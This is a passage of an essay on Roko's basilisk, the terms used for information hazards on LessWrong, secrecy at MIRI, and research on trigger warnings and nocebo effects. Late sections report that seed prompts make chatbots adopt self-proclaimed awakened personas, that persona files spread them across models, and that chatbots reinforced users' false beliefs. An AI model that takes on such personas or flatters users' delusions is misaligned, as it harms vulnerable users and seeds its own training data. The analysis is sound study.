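The best defence of the ban is that a stronger version of the argument might work, which is the reason Yudkowsky gave on Reddit. He said he had never believed Roko's version, because an AI with humanity's values would not torture people, but he worried that another argument of the same kind might survive the obvious objections. He thought no such argument could benefit the people who heard it, so he saw no reason to host any of them. He was also shocked that Roko, who thought the idea would endanger anyone who learned it, had put it on the public internet.

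His 2010 comment supports only part of this account. He already doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger, but he also called the idea "a genuinely dangerous thought" and said that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a greater motive to do evil. He evidently took some version of the threat more seriously than his later explanation might suggest.

The defence is fair as a complaint about Roko's behaviour, and it might justify taking a post down for a few days while people who understand the subject look for a stronger version of the argument. It does not justify a five-year ban, because one can imagine a stronger version of almost any bad argument, and that does not make it likely that one exists. Yudkowsky also claimed that discussion had no benefits, but the refutations were useful to readers who were already frightened. RationalWiki wrote its article, which includes advice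 for worried readers, after some of them emailed its editors for help that LessWrong would not give.

### An ideological hazard

The Conversation reports that Yudkowsky considered the basilisk an information hazard. But Bostrom's term covers only true information, and the argument for the basilisk is unsound. If the argument were sound, the basilisk would be an information hazard of the kind Bostrom calls a commitment hazard, like an ordinary blackmail threat.

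It is still true that Roko made the argument, and learning of it could harm someone who accepts the premises, much as learning of the verse about sea water harms Bob. That makes the basilisk an ideological hazard in Bostrom's terms. It is mainly a danger to people who expect a superintelligence, regard a simulation of themselves as themselves and think threats can work across time. Few people outside LessWrong believed all three in 2010. Explaining the error to people who did would protect them better than silence, and the same is true for Bob.

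### The evidence of distress

Some people were distressed, but the evidence consists of anecdotes and one survey. The colleague in Roko's post had nightmares before Roko published it, so that person must have heard the idea elsewhere, probably at the institute, where people were already discussing something similar. Yudkowsky gave no details of the "psychological damage" in his deletion notice. Roko's own regret seems sincere. He put the chance of harming himself through such ideas at about one in 500, which he did not consider very small. A commenter on Bensinger's post remembered one person, prone to anxiety and obsession, who had been "hideously upset".

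A 2016 survey of LessWrong's present and former users included a question about whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worried about everything, and 79.4% said no. RationalWiki interprets this as a sign of "ongoing concern", but the question covered any anxiety at any time, so someone who had worried briefly in 2010 could also answer yes. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for LessWrong users in general, let alone for anyone else.

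Two more recent cases are far more serious, but the basilisk's part in them is unclear. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Tan describes a breakdown in December 2024 that put him in a psychiatric ward. There he believed that a robotic therapy cat was the basilisk's envoy, that Chinese agents were controlling his parents, and that he had met the Devil and the Virgin Mary. Tan mainly blames months of long conversations with ChatGPT, which had encouraged his grand theories about AI. He also mentions exams, several nights without sleep, a cannabis edible and an earlier, milder breakdown. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist he cites, says that the content of delusions changes with the times: patients in the 1950s thought the CIA was watching them, and patients in the 1990s thought the television was sending them secret messages. The basilisk probably shaped Tan's delusions rather than causing them.

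The other case involves Ziz LaSota and a group of associates whom journalists call the Zizians. *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* (Read, 2025) describes the group as "implicated in at least six murders since 2022". *Zizians* (Kay, 2026), an unsympathetic review of a book by Andy Ngo, links it to eight deaths and presents LaSota as having built a cult out of AI doom and Roko's basilisk. These are journalists' allegations, and they do not establish that fear of the basilisk led anyone to kill.

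There is better evidence that LaSota was afraid. The New York Times reported in 2025 that she had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. That is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little.

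## The words on forums and the case against them, 2011 to 2026

LessWrong users took terms for dangerous ideas from both Bostrom and the SCP Foundation, and often mixed them. Some used "infohazard" as Bostrom did, for things like a laboratory method that somebody could misuse. Others used it for an idea that would hurt whoever heard it. In 2020 a contributor called eukaryote proposed keeping Bostrom's broad meaning for "infohazard" and using a separate term for information that harms the person who knows it.

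### A borrowed word

Eukaryote first chose "memetic hazard", then switched to "cognitohazard" after an objection in the comments. Some of the examples were comic, such as a catchy tune, or the news that Amazon will deliver a five-pound bag of Swedish Fish, news that endangers only people who love those sweets. A more serious example was information that makes suicide easier for someone already at risk.

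Eukaryote believed that the SCP Foundation used "cognitohazard" in the same way. But under the SCP glossary, news about sweets would be an infohazard, because hearing about them is enough to cause the harm. SCP authors often mix up the two terms in the same way.

A contributor working with Convergence Analysis objected to "memetic hazard." Memes can be true or false, so he thought the phrase should cover harmful ideas in general, including those that grow simpler or catchier as people repeat them. Another commenter replied that people already used the phrase for ideas that harm the knower. He argued that giving an existing term a new meaning causes more confusion than inventing a term, and pointed to the Council of Europe, the European Council and the Council of the European Union, which are three different bodies. Someone else wanted to reserve "memetic hazard" for ideas that spread easily,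 regardless of their effect on the people who hold them.

Sandberg's alternative term was "direct information hazard". The defender of "memetic hazard" had largely adopted it in his own work. He conceded that the older phrase had the advantage of sounding cool and frightening, which suits fiction better than research, while Sandberg's was precise but not catchy. Convergence Analysis was then preparing its explainer to clear up misconceptions about information hazards, and the explainer's author added a note on hazards that harm the person who knows the information.

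Yudkowsky later proposed nearly the reverse of eukaryote's scheme. He wanted "infohazard" to mean only information that the hearer would rather not receive, such as a spoiler. The genetic sequence of smallpox doesn't harm a person who reads it, but society is safer if nobody has it, so he thought it needed a different word and settled on "exfohazard". Several commenters answered that Bostrom had already defined "infohazard", and one suggested keeping it for cases like smallpox and using "cognitohazard" for information that harms the hearer. Eukaryote said in the same discussion that "cognitohazard" had not caught on.

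LessWrong's reference page on the subject, last edited in February 2024, follows Bostrom in covering both information that can make the person who knows it dangerous to others and information that can harm that person. Its examples are a formula for making cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes great mental harm. A reader who sees the word "infohazard" on the forum therefore has to work out which kind the writer means.

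### Chatbot personas that people pass on

Some chatbot users may have nearly produced a real memetic hazard in the SCP sense. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez reports searching hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for people who believed they had "awakened" a personality in a chatbot. She calls these personalities Spiral Personas because they talk so much about spirals.

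In a typical case, a user pastes in a short prompt, called a seed, that someone else posted. The chatbot takes on a mystical character that claims to be self-aware. After many conversations, the user begins posting the chatbot's manifestos, and often new seeds for other people to try. Some users also share "spores", which are files describing a persona in enough detail to recreate it on another model. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a burst at the start of April. The vast majority began with ChatGPT 4o.

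The outcomes Lopez describes range from preventing a suicide to causing one. She judges many cases fairly benign but thinks the majority are harmful, mainly because the personas reinforce their users' false beliefs, and she compares the harmful cases to parasitism. Most cases did not involve psychosis.

She tried a few seeds herself, and about half produced the right sort of persona, even on the newer ChatGPT 5. The test was small and informal, but it shows that the prompts can work on a chatbot. Her evidence of harm to people is weaker, because she inferred the harm from strangers' posts and had no comparison group. The strongest predictors she found were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Some of these users might have developed strange beliefs without a chatbot.

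The seeds themselves are not dangerous to read either. Lopez studied many of them and published examples. The harm she describes comes from a long relationship with a chatbot, so people can discuss the phenomenon openly, and a warning not to read about it would protect hardly anyone.

*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up some months later, notes that talk of parasites had so far been mostly descriptive, and considers what predictions follow from the comparison. A critic on LessWrong similarly argued that calling this material a meme would not help anyone predict how far it would spread unless somebody investigated why people choose to pass it on.

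### Trifles, catastrophes and secrets

Eukaryote's definition of a cognitohazard can cover both a bag of sweets and the fatal image in "BLIT". Bostrom's catalogue has the same range. Critics can fairly complain that such a broad word makes small harms sound grave. Eukaryote's defence was that "infohazard" describes the kind of hazard, not how severe it is, just as a paper cut is still an injury.

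That defence works well for the definition but less well for the way people use the word, because people don't usually issue warnings about hazards as minor as paper cuts. When someone announces an infohazard, listeners will reasonably assume that it is serious. The word can also make an idea more attractive. LaSota, the central figure among the Zizians, titled a page of her blog "Infohazardous Glossary". In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that LaSota's title seemed to market the page's contents as powerful occult material.

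Taylor had already argued that the concept is mostly about conflict. She went through 33 of Bostrom's types and found that 21 involved, or might involve, people with opposed interests. Most of the other 12 depended on ways humans differ from ideally rational agents. She pointed out that an ideal agent can never expect to lose by learning a truth.

The reasoning is easiest to see with invented numbers. A walker can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 to her if it is standing and 0 if it has fallen, or take a long road worth 6 either way. She thinks the bridge is as likely to be standing as not. Crossing is worth 5 on average, so she takes the road and gets 6. If someone first tells her the state of the bridge, she crosses when it is standing and takes the road when it is not, which is worth 8 on average. In general,

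average over messages of [best expected value given the message] ≥ best expected value without a message

because she can always ignore what she hears and do what she would have done anyway. A true message may still mislead her on a particular occasion. The theorem says only that she cannot expect to do worse on average.

Taylor concluded that people should be suspicious when someone claims to be hiding information for their own good. Cult leaders often make this claim, and their followers cannot check it without seeing the hidden information. She added that people who keep such secrets chose to learn them and rarely seem to regret it.

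Taylor's theorem applies only when information affects people through their choices. The dying mother in Bostrom's example has nothing to decide, and the letter about her son hurts her directly. The theorem also doesn't cover a flashing cartoon or a blackmailer who selects victims by what they know. Taylor accepted that people are not ideal agents, but the best-documented harms to the knower arise because they are not. Roko also said he wished he had never learned his own idea.

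Yudkowsky's everyday example of a spoiler also counts against her argument. People hide the endings of books behind spoiler tags to protect other readers, and nobody needs to suspect a hidden conflict. But a spoiler tag shows what kind of information it covers, and anyone can click on it. Suspicion makes more sense when the person withholding the information benefits from the silence and the other person cannot check.

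Yudkowsky replied to Taylor that information which helps one person and harms another is already called a "secret". Taylor answered that Bostrom's definition includes secrets, and that Nate Soares had used "infohazard" at MIRI for dangerous technological secrets. When Yudkowsky proposed his own scheme, a commenter joked that under the broad definition a murderer could call his phone's location history an infohazard. Another imagined a church using the word for news of a priest's abuse of children, because it would break churchgoers' hearts. Someone objected that the church could use any word for socially harmful information in the same way. That is true, but people are more likely to ask whom the information harms if it is called "harmful information" than if it is given a technical name.

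### Taylor's account of MIRI

Taylor also had personal reasons for distrusting the word. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she describes working as a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a related organisation that runs workshops on reasoning.) Researchers were told not to ask each other about their work, in case somebody was on a secret project. Colleagues discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when human-level AI would arrive, saying that open discussion among rationalists would make it arrive sooner.

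In October 2017 she had a psychotic breakdown and spent one to two weeks in hospital. She believed she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and for several days she was afraid to move in case she hurt someone. She asks whether this was surprising after more than a year among people who encouraged her to think that a blog post could destroy everything. She also says thinking about AIs that might torture people was part of her job. A commenter doubted anyone at MIRI had asked her to imagine such scenarios in detail.

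Others disputed Taylor's explanation. In a comment on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that she had belonged to a separate circle that regarded ordinary society as corrupt and sometimes used psychedelic drugs to break free of it. Taylor answered in *Occupational Infohazards* that she had taken psychedelics before she knew the circle's central figure well, and that MIRI's secrecy had contributed to her illness. Soares wrote that she was honestly reporting her memories but had misunderstood some of their conversations. In her account, psychedelics, lost sleep and fear at work all played a part, and a single case cannot show how much each mattered.

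Taylor's most serious charge concerns a suicide. She writes that LaSota made her promise secrecy before describing the circumstances, because an "infohazard" was involved. She partly broke the promise and felt guilty about it. It struck her only years later that calling the information an infohazard was helping to conceal how somebody had died. She suspected a wider pattern, but a commenter replied that she had almost no evidence of concealment beyond this case, and that people avoid discussing suicide for ordinary reasons. The commenter was right about the wider pattern, but this case still shows that people can feel obliged to keep information secret when it is called an infohazard.

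Her complaint about secrecy at MIRI also holds however the dispute over her illness is resolved. Staff could not judge whether the rules were necessary, because the rules kept the relevant facts from them. The rules may still have been justified, but a person who invokes an infohazard is asking for trust, and Bostrom had already warned that insiders with secrets do not always deserve it.

### Warnings that frighten people

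The label may also cause some of the fear it warns of. A person who would have dismissed Roko's argument might take it more seriously after hearing that it is dangerous to know. The most closely related experiments are on the side effects of pills and on trigger warnings, which tell people that material may bring back bad experiences.

Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, combined 12 studies. Most of them randomly assigned participants to see a warning or not, and measured their reactions in a single session. APS's *Caution*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the main results:

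- In five studies, people who read a warning were more anxious before they saw the material.
- In nine studies, warnings made no difference to distress, fear or anxiety afterwards.
- In five studies, people with a warning were about as likely to view the material as people without one.
- In three studies, warnings did not affect how well people understood a text.

Bridgland and colleagues also report that warnings sometimes made people more likely to look at the material. According to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, most samples included trauma survivors, so the results do not come only from people with little to fear. But the participants were mainly Western adults, and the studies measured only immediate reactions.

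The results support a modest version of the charge. Warnings make people anxious in advance, but they don't seem to make the material itself more upsetting. This is less reassuring about the basilisk than about a film, because a viewer soon finishes the film and may find that it was bearable, while the basilisk's punishment always lies in the future. All the harm to a worried reader comes from the anxiety beforehand, and no study in the meta-analysis followed people long enough to show how long that might last.

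Warnings also fail to keep most people away. For Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a week-long diary of the warnings they saw. Nearly 90% of those who saw one looked at the content anyway, and said they did so out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of trauma, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. Bridgland, who led the study, suggests that short, vague warnings make people want to find out what they are missing. A warning about an infohazard has to be vague, so it may be especially tempting. The diaries are evidence that warnings rarely deter people, but only weak evidence that warnings attract them, because the study could not show what the same people would have done without a warning.

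People may also overestimate how much others need protecting. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid material, but 71% thought it would lead others to do so. This fits Taylor's suspicion that people who withhold information see their audience as weaker than themselves, although the survey measured beliefs, not behaviour.

### Side effects from a placebo

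A trial of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, provides stronger evidence that expecting harm can be harmful. For *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. Each received 12 bottles, one per month, in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms daily from 0 to 100 and could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill.

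| Type of month | Mean symptom score (95% confidence interval) | Months in which people stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 (4.7 to 11.3) | Not applicable |
| Placebo | 15.4 (12.1 to 18.7) | 38 of 221 |
| Statin | 16.3 (13.0 to 19.6) | 46 of 213 |

Symptoms rose by 8.3 points on the statin and by 7.4 on the placebo. The placebo reproduced about 90% of the increase, a figure the researchers call the nocebo ratio. In a nocebo effect, the reverse of a placebo effect, people feel worse because they expect to. Symptoms led 23 of the 60 participants to stop at least one placebo month early.

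The researchers had planned to calculate a ratio for each participant, but some people had almost no extra symptoms on the statin, which made their ratios meaningless. The average ratio was 2.2, with an interval from −62.3 to 66.7. A statistician advised pooling the data instead, which produced the 90% figure. The underlying comparison is more reliable than the ratio, because symptoms clearly rose on the placebo and differed little between placebo and statin.

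The trial shows that people can suffer real symptoms from something harmless when they have reason to fear it, but this may carry over only partly to frightening ideas. All the participants had already felt ill on statins, so they had learned to connect tablets with symptoms, and Howard and colleagues did not vary what they told people to expect. The closest parallel is a reader who is already anxious about the basilisk, rather than a newcomer who sees the word "cognitohazard" for the first time. Despite the basilisk's reputation, most respondents to LessWrong's 2016 survey said that it had never made them anxious. Researchers could test the effect of labels directly by giving people the same argument under different ones, such as "cognitohazard" and "failed thought experiment", and asking about their fears some weeks later.

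After the trial, a doctor and a nurse discussed each participant's own results with them. Six months later, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again, including 10 who had stopped tablets early during the trial because of side effects. The follow-up had no comparison group, so some might have restarted anyway, but the result is what one would expect if seeing how a fear works can weaken it.

### Ideas that bring about their own objects

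An idea can also help create the thing it describes. This is usually called "hyperstition", a word from a group of theorists at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. The basilisk would be a hyperstition if people built a vengeful AI because they had read about one. This differs from the nocebo effect, which doesn't require the feared thing to exist. Yudkowsky came close to describing a hyperstition in 2010, when he told Roko that thinking about blackmailers in enough detail could give them a motive.

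Some users of the Spiral Personas are trying to do something similar on purpose. Lopez found that many of their manifestos were explicitly meant to get the personas' beliefs into the training data of future chatbots. She does not show that this has worked.
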